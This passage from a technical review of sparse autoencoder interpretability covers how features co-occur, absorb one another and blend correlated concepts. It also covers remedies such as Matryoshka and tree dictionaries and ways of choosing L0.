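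Other researchers have used different units and measures. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) links features that fire in the same sentence of a biology textbook. In its graph, which was built without chapter labels, inheritance, biotechnology, the endocrine system and the respiratory system occupy separate regions. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) counts firings over whole samples and uses normalized mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one feature fired reduces uncertainty about whether the other did. Keeping the top 1% of pairs and discarding groups of fewer than four features left 814 clusters.

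Topic overlap gives little reason to change a label. A feature for loops and a feature for variable names can both be active in the same program and keep their separate meanings. The main danger is that an explainer may include the shared topic in the label of a feature unrelated to it. The clusters based on single tokens are more relevant to whether labels combine, because two features active in the same 256-token block may never be active on the same token.

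The features that fire on a token can also reflect its role in the text. Bolik and colleagues grouped 30,000 short texts by how many active features their tokens shared. One group consisted of disambiguation entries, in which a name is followed by "may refer to" and a list. These texts shared the most features on the names, although every name was different. Features shared by so many unrelated names probably represent the name's role in this kind of entry.

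### Adding adjectives to a noun

The clusters come from features that fire together in existing text. In the "yellow shovel" experiment, Bolik and colleagues instead made controlled changes to the text. When they added adjectives to a noun, typically between 20% and 60% of the noun's features switched off. This loss rate doesn't count any new features that switched on.

The first of the five adjectives made the largest difference. In deeper layers, it switched off about half of the noun's features. Adding the other four typically raised that share by about 20 percentage points, with smaller increases after the second adjective. Early layers, where the model is closer to processing individual words, kept more of the noun's features.

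Bolik and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a noun with a description differently from a bare noun, so that further adjectives have less effect. The experiment does not show how much of the loss is specific to adjectives, because it included no paraphrases such as "Here is a shovel."

### A control with known concepts

The losses are notable because sparse autoencoders can preserve a combination when their dictionaries are wide enough, as Bolik and colleagues showed with a control on artificial data. They recorded which features fired for concept A alone, for concept B alone, and for A and B together. A dictionary is union-consistent if the third set equals the first two combined.

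Suppose A activates features 1 and 2, B activates feature 3, and A and B together activate features 1, 3 and 4. The expected union is features 1, 2 and 3. Recall is 2/3 because one of the three expected features is missing, and precision is 2/3 because one of the three active features is unexpected. Jaccard similarity, which counts both errors, is 2/4.

With 10, 50 or 100 concepts in a space of 50 dimensions, all three scores typically ranged from 0.8 to 1. The scores dropped most clearly in narrow dictionaries, where a feature often has to represent parts of several concepts. The result also held in 1,000 dimensions with up to 5,000 concepts, if the dictionary was wide enough. When Bolik and colleagues took the concept directions from a real Gemma dictionary instead, the scores fell at widths of around 200 features but recovered at larger widths.

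An ordinary autoencoder can therefore keep the noun's features if the model simply adds an adjective's vector to the noun's. But the control was easier than real text because its test vectors contained only one or two concepts, and its concepts occurred independently. In real text, concepts such as shovels and gardens tend to occur together. In a toy model in *A is for Absorption* (2024), an autoencoder recovered four independent concepts perfectly but failed to do so when one of them occurred only alongside another. The losses in real models could therefore come from training dictionaries on correlated concepts, even if the models do simply add the vectors.

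### Where the lost features went

A feature that is missing at one layer may have been active earlier. To check this, Bolik and colleagues applied the dictionary for the layer where the loss occurred to the activations of all preceding layers. In the middle layers of most Gemma and GPT-2 dictionaries, 50% to 80% of the lost features had been active before. The share was about 40% throughout Llama 3.1 8B and about 80% in Mistral 7B, though only a few layers of Mistral had dictionaries.

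In the Gemma models, most of these features had been active on the noun, not just on another word in the phrase. This suggests that the model represented the corresponding concepts at the noun and later stopped representing them. In the Gemma models and GPT-2, the share of features found in an earlier layer fell after the middle layers, even though later layers have more predecessors in which a feature could appear. Many of the later losses therefore need another explanation.

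The second check used each lost feature's value before the activation function. Bolik and colleagues classed a value as near zero if it lay between −θ and θ, and as negative if it was below −θ. For the Gemma dictionaries, θ is the threshold that a feature must exceed to fire. In the main Gemma model, about 80% of previously active features were near zero, and these appeared to have faded from the noun rather than been suppressed.

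This classification is coarser than it sounds. A lost feature cannot have a value above θ in these dictionaries, because it would still be firing. The near-zero group therefore includes both features that fell just short of the threshold and features whose values dropped to zero. The difference matters because a small change in strength is much weaker evidence about the noun's meaning than a complete disappearance.

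The type of dictionary may also explain some differences between models. In Mistral, almost all the lost features that had been active earlier were negative. Its dictionary uses ReLU, which switches off a feature only at zero or below, and Bolik and colleagues set θ to 0.1 for it, which could be tiny compared with typical values. In GPT-2, neither group was large, so many lost features probably still had clearly positive values. This can happen because GPT-2's dictionaries use TopK, which switches off even a positive feature if K others are stronger.

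### Possible causes of the losses

That fixed budget probably causes much of the loss in GPT-2. It cannot be the general cause, because the number of active features varies in the Gemma and Mistral dictionaries, and they lose features at similar rates.

Interference is possible in any dictionary with more directions than dimensions. In the invented dictionary for "ferry", "boats and ships" points along (1, 0) and "cookery" along (−0.6, 0.8). Adding 2 units of "cookery" lowers the value of "boats and ships" by 1.2. On "ferry", the value falls from 3 to 1.8, so the feature stays active. If the value had started at 1, the feature would have switched off.

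How often this happens depends on more than the angle between directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define effective interference between two features as

I = ρ × π × M

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between their directions, π is the share of inputs on which both are active, and M is the average product of their activations on those inputs. Two features with strongly overlapping directions don't interfere if they never fire together. Costa and Tolooshams also found that some autoencoders, trained under constraints, selectively reduce the overlap between features that do fire together. Common combinations may therefore suffer less interference than the crowded geometry suggests, while rare combinations get less of this protection.

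Bolik and colleagues tested interference by summing as many as 2,000 randomly chosen feature directions, scaling the sum to the length of a bare noun's activation vector, and adding it to that vector. With positive weights, this switched off about as many features as real adjectives did in some early and middle layers of Gemma. But the simulated losses did not match the way the real losses rose with depth. They also differed greatly between model families, whereas the real losses were similar. Interference probably contributes to the losses, but it doesn't account for their pattern. The test cannot establish how large the contribution is, because a random mixture of hundreds of features is a poor imitation of "yellow".

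Another possible cause is absorption, in which a specific feature, such as one for coloured tools, replaces a general one for tools. Matryoshka dictionaries had similar losses, which is evidence against absorption being the main cause. But all the Matryoshka dictionaries were for Gemma 3 models and all the ordinary ones were for other models, so a difference between the models could have hidden a benefit of Matryoshka training.

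The remaining explanation is that the model recomputes the noun in context. By the later layers, the vector at "shovel" has to help predict what follows "a yellow shovel", which may require different information from predicting what follows "a shovel". Recomputation fits the increase with depth, the large effect of the first adjective and the features that were active on the noun in earlier layers. It is the best single explanation of these results, although none of the experiments tests it directly. If it is right, the absence of the labels accurately reflects what the model represents at that layer, and it is a mistake to expect a noun to have the same labels everywhere.

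Other evidence suggests that some features accompany a concept across contexts. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) linked features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B into groups if their activations rose and fell together over a prompt. The main group for China contained the same features in prompts about its capital as in prompts about its currency. This need not contradict the adjective experiment, because the two studies selected features differently. Deng and colleagues kept only the five strongest features on each token and removed those that fire on more than 1% of ordinary tokens, while Bolik and colleagues counted every active feature equally. A concept may have a few strong features that persist and many weaker ones that change with the context.

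Whether the feature labelled "shovel" persists would matter a great deal to a reader, but it cannot be determined from the loss rate. Bolik and colleagues found that the labels of lost features scored slightly lower on detection than those of surviving features, though the difference was small compared with the variation within each set. Even a stable group of features may not have useful labels. None of the groups that Deng and colleagues found in prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain.

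## Features that never fire together

A feature for "Monday" and a feature for "Tuesday" should never fire on the same token, because no word means both days. A feature for animals and a feature for birds may also never fire together, even though every bird is an animal, because training favours a dictionary that describes a robin with one feature instead of two.

Natural exclusion does not harm labels. Someone can label a feature "Monday" without knowing that a "Tuesday" feature exists, and the label will be right wherever the feature fires. Exclusion that comes from training is more of a problem. The animal feature in this example responds to "animals, except birds", and nobody can write that label without knowing about the bird feature.

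Both kinds of exclusion give a joint firing count of zero, so the count can't be used to distinguish them. A better test is to check whether the concept is present when its feature is inactive. When the "Monday" feature is inactive on the token "Tuesday", the concept is absent too, but an "animal" feature can be inactive on "robin" even though a robin is an animal.

### Why sparsity favours splitting

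Ayonrinde and colleagues explain artificial exclusion with a model of two concepts, A and B. Each is either present or absent, and adds a fixed vector when present. A occurs on a share p_A of tokens, B on a share p_B, and both together on a share p_AB.

A dictionary with one feature for each concept can rebuild every case, because it can add the two vectors when both concepts are present. A dictionary with three features, "A only", "B only" and "both", rebuilds every case equally well. The average numbers of active features are

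two features: L0 = p_A + p_B

three features: L0 = (p_A − p_AB) + (p_B − p_AB) + p_AB = p_A + p_B − p_AB

If A and B ever occur together, the three-feature dictionary is sparser. This is a simple case of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones.

Description length gives a different answer. Let H(p) be the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. If each feature's state is sent separately, the costs are

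two features: H(p_A) + H(p_B)

three features: H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB)

This table gives the results when p_A and p_B are both 0.2:

| Share of tokens with both concepts | Features | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | A; B | 0.40 | 1.44 |
| 0.04 | A only; B only; both | 0.36 | 1.51 |
| 0.15 | A; B | 0.40 | 1.44 |
| 0.15 | A only; B only; both | 0.25 | 1.18 |

If A and B are independent, the share is 0.04. At that share, sparsity favours splitting, but description length favours keeping A and B. At a share of 0.15, both criteria favour splitting. The two descriptions are equally long at a share of about 0.087, where the correlation between A and B is about 0.3.

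The two dictionaries carry the same information, so a code that used all the dependencies between features would need the same number of bits for either, 1.44 when the share is 0.04 and 1.15 when it is 0.15. Any bits above that come from treating the features as independent. Choosing the shorter description therefore means choosing the dictionary whose features are closer to statistical independence, which may not be the one with the simpler labels.

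An explainer given only examples of the "A only" feature will probably label it "A". This label is correct whenever the feature fires, but the feature fires on only 80% of the tokens that contain A when the share is 0.04, and on only 25% when it is 0.15. A reader who assumes that A is absent whenever the feature is inactive will often be wrong.

### Animals and birds

Concepts that contain other concepts lead to the same conflict. Suppose that half of all tokens are about animals and a quarter are about birds. These rates are unrealistic but keep the arithmetic simple.

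| Features and code | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| "animal, except birds" and "bird", sent separately | 0.50 | 1.62 |
| "animal" and "bird", sent separately | 0.75 | 1.81 |
| "animal", then "bird" only if "animal" is active | 0.75 | 1.50 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the exclusive features with the parent-child code in the last row. The parent-child code uses H(p_A) + p_A × H(p_B|A) bits, where p_B|A is the share of animal tokens that are about birds. It is shorter because it uses no bits to encode whether a token is about birds when the token is not about an animal. Their paper gives the L0 of this code as p_A + p_B|A, which would be 1.0 here, but the expected number of active features is p_A + p_B, or 0.75.

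The middle row shows what an ordinary autoencoder would produce if it kept both concepts whole. It is the longest of the three descriptions, so choosing the shortest description is not enough to restore the plain label "animal". The saving depends on a dictionary with the hierarchy built in. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider such trees compatible with independent additivity, because a person can understand each tree without looking at the others. Within a tree, though, the reader still has to know which feature is the parent.

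With exclusive features, a label can also become wrong when somebody trains a wider dictionary. If the wider dictionary has a separate feature for robins, the counterpart of the "bird" feature may respond only to birds other than robins, so the label "bird" would no longer fit.

### Composed features in toy models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested whether autoencoders learn combinations of concepts. They used two sets of two concepts, like two colours and two shapes, and trained tiny networks with two hidden dimensions on inputs that always combined one concept from each set. The networks stored the two concepts in each set, which never occurred together, as opposite directions.

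For example, let "red" be (1, 0), "blue" (−1, 0), "triangle" (0, 1) and "square" (0, −1). A red triangle is then (1, 1). The "red" and "triangle" features can rebuild it with activations that add up to 2. A single "red triangle" feature, pointing along the diagonal, needs an activation of only √2 (about 1.41), so a penalty on activations favours the single feature.

The autoencoders mostly learned such combinations across a hundredfold range of learning rates and penalty strengths, and did so even more consistently when the strengths of the two concepts varied independently. When 75% of the inputs contained only one concept, the autoencoders learned the true concepts more often, but still not reliably.

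Anders and colleagues also tried penalizing features for having similar directions, but this did not help. The four diagonals are at right angles or opposite to one another, just like the four true directions, so the penalty does not favor the true ones.

This setup is unusually favourable to combinations because it has as many pairs as concepts. Ten colours and ten shapes would give 20 concepts but 100 pairs, each much rarer. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to recover the true concepts in such cases, though perhaps not if one pair remains very common. The artificial-data control by Bolik and colleagues supports this, since wide dictionaries mostly preserved combinations of independent concepts.

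### Feature absorption

Splitting is often harmless. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, *A is for Absorption* describes one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to find and label, and a reader may prefer two features to one.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still fires on most of its cases. It stops firing only on a few, where more specific features fire instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the effect and reproduced it in a toy model of four concepts, one occurring on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each.

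When one of the rarer concepts occurred only alongside the common one, the common concept's feature stopped firing whenever the rarer concept was present. The direction of the rarer concept's feature became the sum of the two concepts' directions. For this pair, L0 fell from 0.30 to 0.25 with no loss of accuracy. The two features for the other concepts did not change.

The general feature's label now omits an exception, and the specific feature's label may omit part of that feature's meaning.

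### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in real language models, Chanin and colleagues used a spelling task with clear right answers. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the first letter from the model's activations. In every Gemma Scope dictionary they tested, the best matching feature for each letter did worse than the probe. In dictionaries with a low L0, these features seldom fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In dictionaries with a high L0, they missed few of the right words but fired on many wrong ones.

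Feature 6,510 of one dictionary for layer 3 seems to mean "starts with S", and has an F1 score of 0.81 as a classifier for such words. But it doesn't fire on "short", where feature 1,085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. The direction of feature 1,085 has a cosine of 0.12 with that of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the cosine for feature 6,510. But feature 1,085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6,510 does on the words that activate it, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's state.

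The model uses the component of feature 1,085 that lies along the probe direction. Zeroing this feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other feature did. After the researchers removed that component, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

A person who reads the label "short" can work out that the word starts with S, but a program that monitors feature 6,510 cannot. Chanin and colleagues worry about applications where a feature has to catch every instance of bias or deceptive behaviour, because a feature could seem reliable and still miss arbitrary cases.

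They measured how often absorption happens in four steps:

1. Find the features that together represent a letter, starting with the best one and adding another if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fires.
3. Estimate how much each active feature contributes to the model's correct answer on each of these words.
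4. Count an absorption if the most important feature has a cosine with the probe above 0.025 and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They think the rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words where several features share the absorbed meaning and words where the general feature fires only weakly.

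The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the spelling information to a later token. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a version that works in every layer. It measures each feature's contribution to the probe instead of its effect on the model's answer, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains. This version therefore doesn't provide direct evidence that the model uses the absorbed meaning.

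### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.49 in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40. That dictionary used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of for each token.

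That rate may not be typical of other concepts. Every word has a first letter, so any feature for a single word can absorb the feature for that word's first letter. Few specific features always imply a concept such as sarcasm.

Absorption also occurs outside spelling. Bussmann and colleagues trained a series of dictionaries on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the 300-feature dictionary, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. The corresponding feature in a 1,000-feature dictionary did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own features. A reader who examined only that general feature would not learn that the model treats Lily as a female name.

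Theory also suggests that the effect is hard to avoid. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that when concepts form a hierarchy, training can settle into absorption patterns. In its example, one feature responds to Border Collies and another to the three other dog breeds. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", and concludes that features reflect the tool's assumptions as well as the network's behaviour.

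Strong sparsity pressure can also have the opposite effect, in which a general feature replaces specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too. In their model, *k* related concepts are active at once. Each consists of a shared direction of length 1 plus a part of its own, of length α. If each active feature costs λ, a feature for every concept costs λk in total. The shared direction alone costs λ, plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

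λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With two active concepts and α = 0.5, this happens when λ is above 0.5. It never happens with only one active concept, because the shared direction saves nothing and adds an error. The result therefore matters less for concepts that seldom occur on the same token, like apples and bananas, than for concepts that occur together.

### Why strong examples hide absorption

An explainer is shown texts on which a feature fires, so it can miss absorption, in which the feature fails to fire on texts that fit its label. All of the strongest examples of feature 6,510 can start with S even if the feature doesn't fire on some words that start with S.

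More examples would not help much if each exception is rare. Suppose one specific word accounts for 1% of a general concept's occurrences. Even if the feature fired on that word, 40 random examples would omit it 67% of the time, so its absence is almost no evidence of a gap.

Detection tests will usually miss the exception too, because their random non-activating passages will seldom include "short". Sensitivity tests are better suited to finding gaps, but they can find this one only if the language model happens to generate the exception.

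### Matryoshka dictionaries

Matryoshka training counters absorption by requiring the early features to reconstruct the input without the later ones. In the example of animals and birds, suppose the smallest nested dictionary contains only the animal feature. If that feature doesn't fire on birds, the dictionary has no feature for a quarter of the tokens. Its reconstruction improves if the feature fires on every animal, including birds, which a later feature describes more precisely.

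In artificial data with a known tree of concepts, the Matryoshka autoencoder of Bussmann and colleagues kept parent features active alongside their children, while an ordinary autoencoder did not. In Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, and one feature per letter was enough instead of three.

The drawbacks were modest. The Matryoshka dictionary explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Its automatic labels scored about as well as the BatchTopK dictionary's, but this is not strong evidence that they are equally good, because the usual tests hardly detect the gaps that Matryoshka training removes.

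Features within the same nested level can still absorb one another, because the loss never requires one of them to work without the rest. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) also point out that Matryoshka features can differ between training runs. They trained a Matryoshka dictionary seven times in succession, each time carrying over the encoder directions of the features that mattered most to the model's predictions. A core of 197 features survived the last two rounds. New dictionaries built around this core had better absorption scores, but their label scores dropped sharply at the lowest values of L0.

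### Dictionaries with explicit parents and children

Matryoshka training encourages a hierarchy but doesn't record which feature belongs under which. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives each feature of a small top-level dictionary its own smaller autoencoder for finer distinctions, such as breeds under "dog". *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each lower feature to a parent and lets it fire only when the parent does.

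In GPT-2 Small, the tree dictionaries performed about as well as Matryoshka ones on absorption and splitting. They also contained many more pairs of features whose directions both matched the child's concept. Their main drawback was that many of their features never fired. Features with the same parent (siblings) fired together less than 3% of the time, which Cao and colleagues interpret as evidence that siblings cover different cases. But artificial exclusion between siblings would produce the same pattern, so the low rate does not show that their labels are complete.

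Their paper also shows why firing patterns alone cannot establish a hierarchy. One feature fires mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning". Another fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", and the time feature is always weakly active on those tokens too. The usual rule is that a child feature fires only when its parent does, so the politics feature would be wrongly classed as a child of the time feature. Very common features cause similar mistakes. One with no clear meaning fired on 20% of tokens and appeared to be the parent of many unrelated features.

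Cao and colleagues exclude such pairs by also requiring both directions to point towards the child's concept, as measured by a probe. A bird feature and an animal feature should both help to reconstruct a robin, whereas the time feature does little to help reconstruct "Republican".

### Disagreement about the best remedy

Costa, Fel and colleagues argue in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) that existing autoencoders, including Matryoshka ones, fail to capture hierarchies faithfully. They propose using matching pursuit instead, which chooses the feature that best matches the activation vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. On artificial trees, where parents and children had perpendicular directions, matching pursuit preserved the structure better than the other methods.

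On GPT-2, however, Cao and colleagues found that matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but did significantly worse than TopK on both absorption and splitting. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a larger artificial test: Matryoshka dictionaries matched the known features best, while matching pursuit gave the most accurate reconstructions. The main version of this test, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also uses, has 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in hierarchies. The evidence so far favours Matryoshka training over matching pursuit for keeping general labels accurate, although the first-letter test covers only one kind of hierarchy.

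Matryoshka training does not guarantee that a dictionary learns the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data that combined 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. A TopK dictionary recovered nearly all of them in one setting.

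*C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty on activation patterns across many samples, whereas an earlier method, OrtSAE, constrains the features' directions. Combining the two gave better results than OrtSAE alone.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, address a kind of splitting unrelated to hierarchy. Some concepts, such as the months, vary along more than one dimension. If only one feature may fire at a time, a dictionary needs many directions to cover the variations closely. For example, covering every direction in a plane to within 10% of the vector's length takes 32 features, but only four if two can fire together. In Mistral 7B, 12 features dominated an ordinary dictionary's representation of the months. Dalili and Mahdavi's method, which replaces single directions with small groups of directions, needed two groups.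 It also reduced absorption but made reconstruction somewhat worse.

### Adding the exceptions to the labels

For the many existing dictionaries, correcting the labels may be easier than training replacements. Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption could even help reveal hierarchies, because it affects the encoder and the decoder differently. In their toy model, the specific feature's decoder direction includes the general concept, while the general feature's encoder keeps that feature inactive when the specific concept is present. They warn that a mismatch between encoder and decoder may have other causes.

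A search for this pattern could produce a list of likely exceptions for each general feature, which someone could then check on real texts. The label for feature 6,510 would become "starts with S, except where feature 1,085 or another listed feature fires". That label is more accurate, but it applies to only one dictionary, and readers need the labels of the features it names to understand it.

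## When correlated concepts blend into one feature

Absorption changes which tokens a feature fires on. Correlation between concepts can also change a feature's direction, and so what the feature adds to the reconstruction. A feature can then fire on exactly the tokens its label predicts while adding part of a second concept that the label doesn't mention. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) described and named this effect in *Feature Hedging*. It occurs when a dictionary has too few features for all the concepts, so the feature for one concept also partly represents another.

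### One feature for two concepts

Consider a dictionary with a single feature and two concepts, "animal" and "bird", whose directions f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. On 30% of tokens only "animal" is present, and the activation vector is f₁. On 10% both are present, and it is f₁ + f₂. On the rest it is zero. There are no offsets and no sparsity penalty, and the feature is tied, meaning that its encoder and decoder use the same direction *d*, also of length 1. If *d* lies at an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂, then

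d = cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · f₂

The squared error on a token is the squared length of its activation vector minus the square of the part that lies along *d*. For an animal that isn't a bird, this is 1 − cos²θ, or sin²θ. For a bird, it is 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)², or 1 − sin 2θ. The average over all tokens is

L(θ) = 0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The derivative is zero when tan 2θ = 2 × 0.1 / 0.3, at an angle of about 17 degrees. The average error there is 0.070, compared with 0.1 for a feature that points exactly along f₁. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that most animals are birds, tan 2θ is 6 and the best angle is about 40 degrees, close to halfway between the concepts. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for both cases and found that adding a sparsity penalty did not noticeably move the minimum. An earlier blog post on the work, also called *Feature Hedging*, solves an equivalent equation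 and notes that the best direction is exactly f₁ only if the second concept never occurs.

Tilting the feature reduces the overall squared error because squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight. A pure "animal" feature has no error on a dog but an error of 1 on a robin. The tilted feature has an error of 0.08 on the dog and 0.45 on the robin.

The tilted feature's activation is 0.96 on a dog, 1.25 on a robin and zero where there is no animal, so the label "animal" perfectly describes when it fires. But on the dog, the feature adds 0.92 of "animal" and 0.28 of "bird" to the reconstruction. On the robin, it adds only 0.36 of "bird", although the concept is fully present. The feature's direction matches the average animal in the data better than the concept "animal".

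### Positive and negative correlation

Real autoencoders have a constant offset, which changes the result. Suppose that a feature has an activation of 1 whenever concept A is present and 0 otherwise. The squared error is then lowest if the offset contains the average amount of concept B on tokens without A, and the feature's direction contains the difference

P(B | A) − P(B | not A)

This is zero if A and B are independent, positive if they tend to occur together and negative if they tend to occur apart. The calculation is only approximate, because training also changes the encoder, but it predicts the signs that Chanin and colleagues found. They trained autoencoders with one feature on artificial data in which A was present on 25% of inputs:

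| Relation between A and B | P(B given A) | P(B given not A) | Part of B in the feature | Does a stronger sparsity penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | none | not needed |
| B occurs only with A | 0.2 | 0 | positive, about a quarter as large as the part of A | no |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | positive | yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | negative | no |

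In the independent case, the offset included 0.2 of B, which is exactly B's average. The penalty helps only with ordinary positive correlation, where the added part of B makes the feature fire on some inputs that contain B without A. In the other two cases, blending causes no extra firing for the penalty to reduce.

When the autoencoder had two features, it recovered both concepts perfectly under positive and negative correlation, even with a weak penalty. If B occurs only with A, however, a second feature leads to absorption. And if two concepts always occur together, extra width cannot reliably separate them. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no method that learns only from reconstruction can do so without further assumptions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that separately trained autoencoders will learn nearly the same features under certain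 conditions, including that concepts appear in combinations varied enough to isolate each one.

### Setting L0 too low

A dictionary with enough features can still blend concepts if too few of the features are allowed to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this with five perpendicular concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so an input contained two on average. One concept had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

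A BatchTopK dictionary with five features learned the concepts perfectly at an L0 of 2. The researchers then started another dictionary at the correct solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8. The features for the other four concepts each gained a positive component of the fifth concept, but no component of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, the added component was negative. Across correlations from −0.5 to 0.5, the sign and size of the blending followed the correlation, with no blending at zero. Blending also increased as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the features hardly resembled the concepts.

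In a larger test, with 50 concepts of which 11 were present on average, a dictionary trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post on these experiments, concludes that the usual method of comparing dictionaries by their reconstruction at equal L0 can rank a correct dictionary below a badly blended one. Too low an L0 damaged every feature, while too high an L0 damaged some and left many correct. Training that began at an L0 of 2 and rose to 11 still ended with many wrong features, but training that began at 20 and fell to 11 found the right ones.

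Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when some inputs contain more concepts than L0 allows, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the squared error. The proof doesn't fully explain their experiments. It assumes only that concepts sometimes occur together, and its formula always favours positive blending, but the trained dictionaries had no blending at zero correlation and negative blending at negative correlation. The mismatch probably arises because the proof leaves out the offset, which can supply the average amount of a missing concept. The remainder then varies with the other concepts according to their correlation.

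### Evidence from language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts, so the evidence from real models is indirect. Chanin and colleagues reasoned that if a feature contains part of an unrepresented concept, giving that concept its own feature should remove that part from the old one. They trained dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, added 64 features to each, and continued training each alongside a copy without the added features. They measured how far the old features' decoder directions had moved along the new ones, relative to the copy, and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. Absorption should not affect this measure, because it leaves the general feature's decoder direction unchanged.

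The movement was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, and it was still above zero at 65,536. Both results are hard to interpret. Adding 64 features enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but one of 65,536 by only about a thousandth, so the average old feature would probably move less in a larger dictionary anyway. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because training tends to move features within the part of the space where activations vary most. The new features lie there too, so some overlap would be likely even without blending.

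For example, when the researchers added one feature to a dictionary of 8,192, the new feature came to fire on links to CSS style sheets in the code of web pages. Of the old features, number 3,094 lost the largest part of the new feature's direction. It fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets but also for other files. Before the addition, "the HTML attribute 'rel'" would have been a good label for when feature 3,094 fired, but its direction also contained part of "style sheet".

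Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. They tested each dictionary on more than 100 classification tasks, using classifiers limited to a few features. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200. Most public dictionaries whose L0 they could find were below 100. The newer Qwen-Scope dictionaries, at 50 and 100, are also below the peak, although the best L0 for those models could be different.

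The same two researchers later built *SynthSAEBench*, an artificial test in which stronger correlation between concepts raised the explained variance of most dictionaries but slightly lowered their F1 scores, as blending would predict. Correlation had a smaller effect than superposition, and the researchers suspect it also has a smaller effect than hierarchy. The best dictionaries reached an F1 of about 0.88, whereas probes trained on the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the most common concepts, so the activations contained information that the dictionaries failed to separate. Most of the direct evidence on hedging comes from this one group, and its clearest results are on artificial data.

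### Ways of choosing L0

Since reconstruction error can be lower for the wrong dictionary, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how similar the features' directions are by averaging the absolute cosine between every pair of decoder directions. If two features for perpendicular concepts both lean 17 degrees towards the same third concept, their cosine rises from zero to about 0.08. In the test with 50 concepts, the average was lowest at the correct L0 of 11.

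In real models the minimum can be hard to find. The curve for Llama had a clear minimum, but a curve for Gemma was almost flat over a wide range. The point just before the average rises steeply as L0 falls was more useful. It was at an L0 near 200 in both models and matched the best classification results. The researchers say the method is better at ruling out L0 values that are far too low than at finding the best value, and they advise combining it with classification tests where labelled data exist.

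There may be no single best L0. On Gemma, some features seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more blended. JumpReLU dictionaries, with their separate thresholds, worked better at high L0 than BatchTopK ones. The best L0 also depends on width. With only 25 features for the 50 concepts, it was near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common concepts that were present, and some blending remained because the dictionary was too narrow. Dictionaries with 4,096 features did well on *SynthSAEBench* at an L0 of about 25, although an average of 34 concepts were present.

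Other methods have their own problems:

- Description length, proposed by Ayonrinde and colleagues, requires dictionaries that reconstruct about equally well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that it therefore can't choose between values of L0 at a fixed width.
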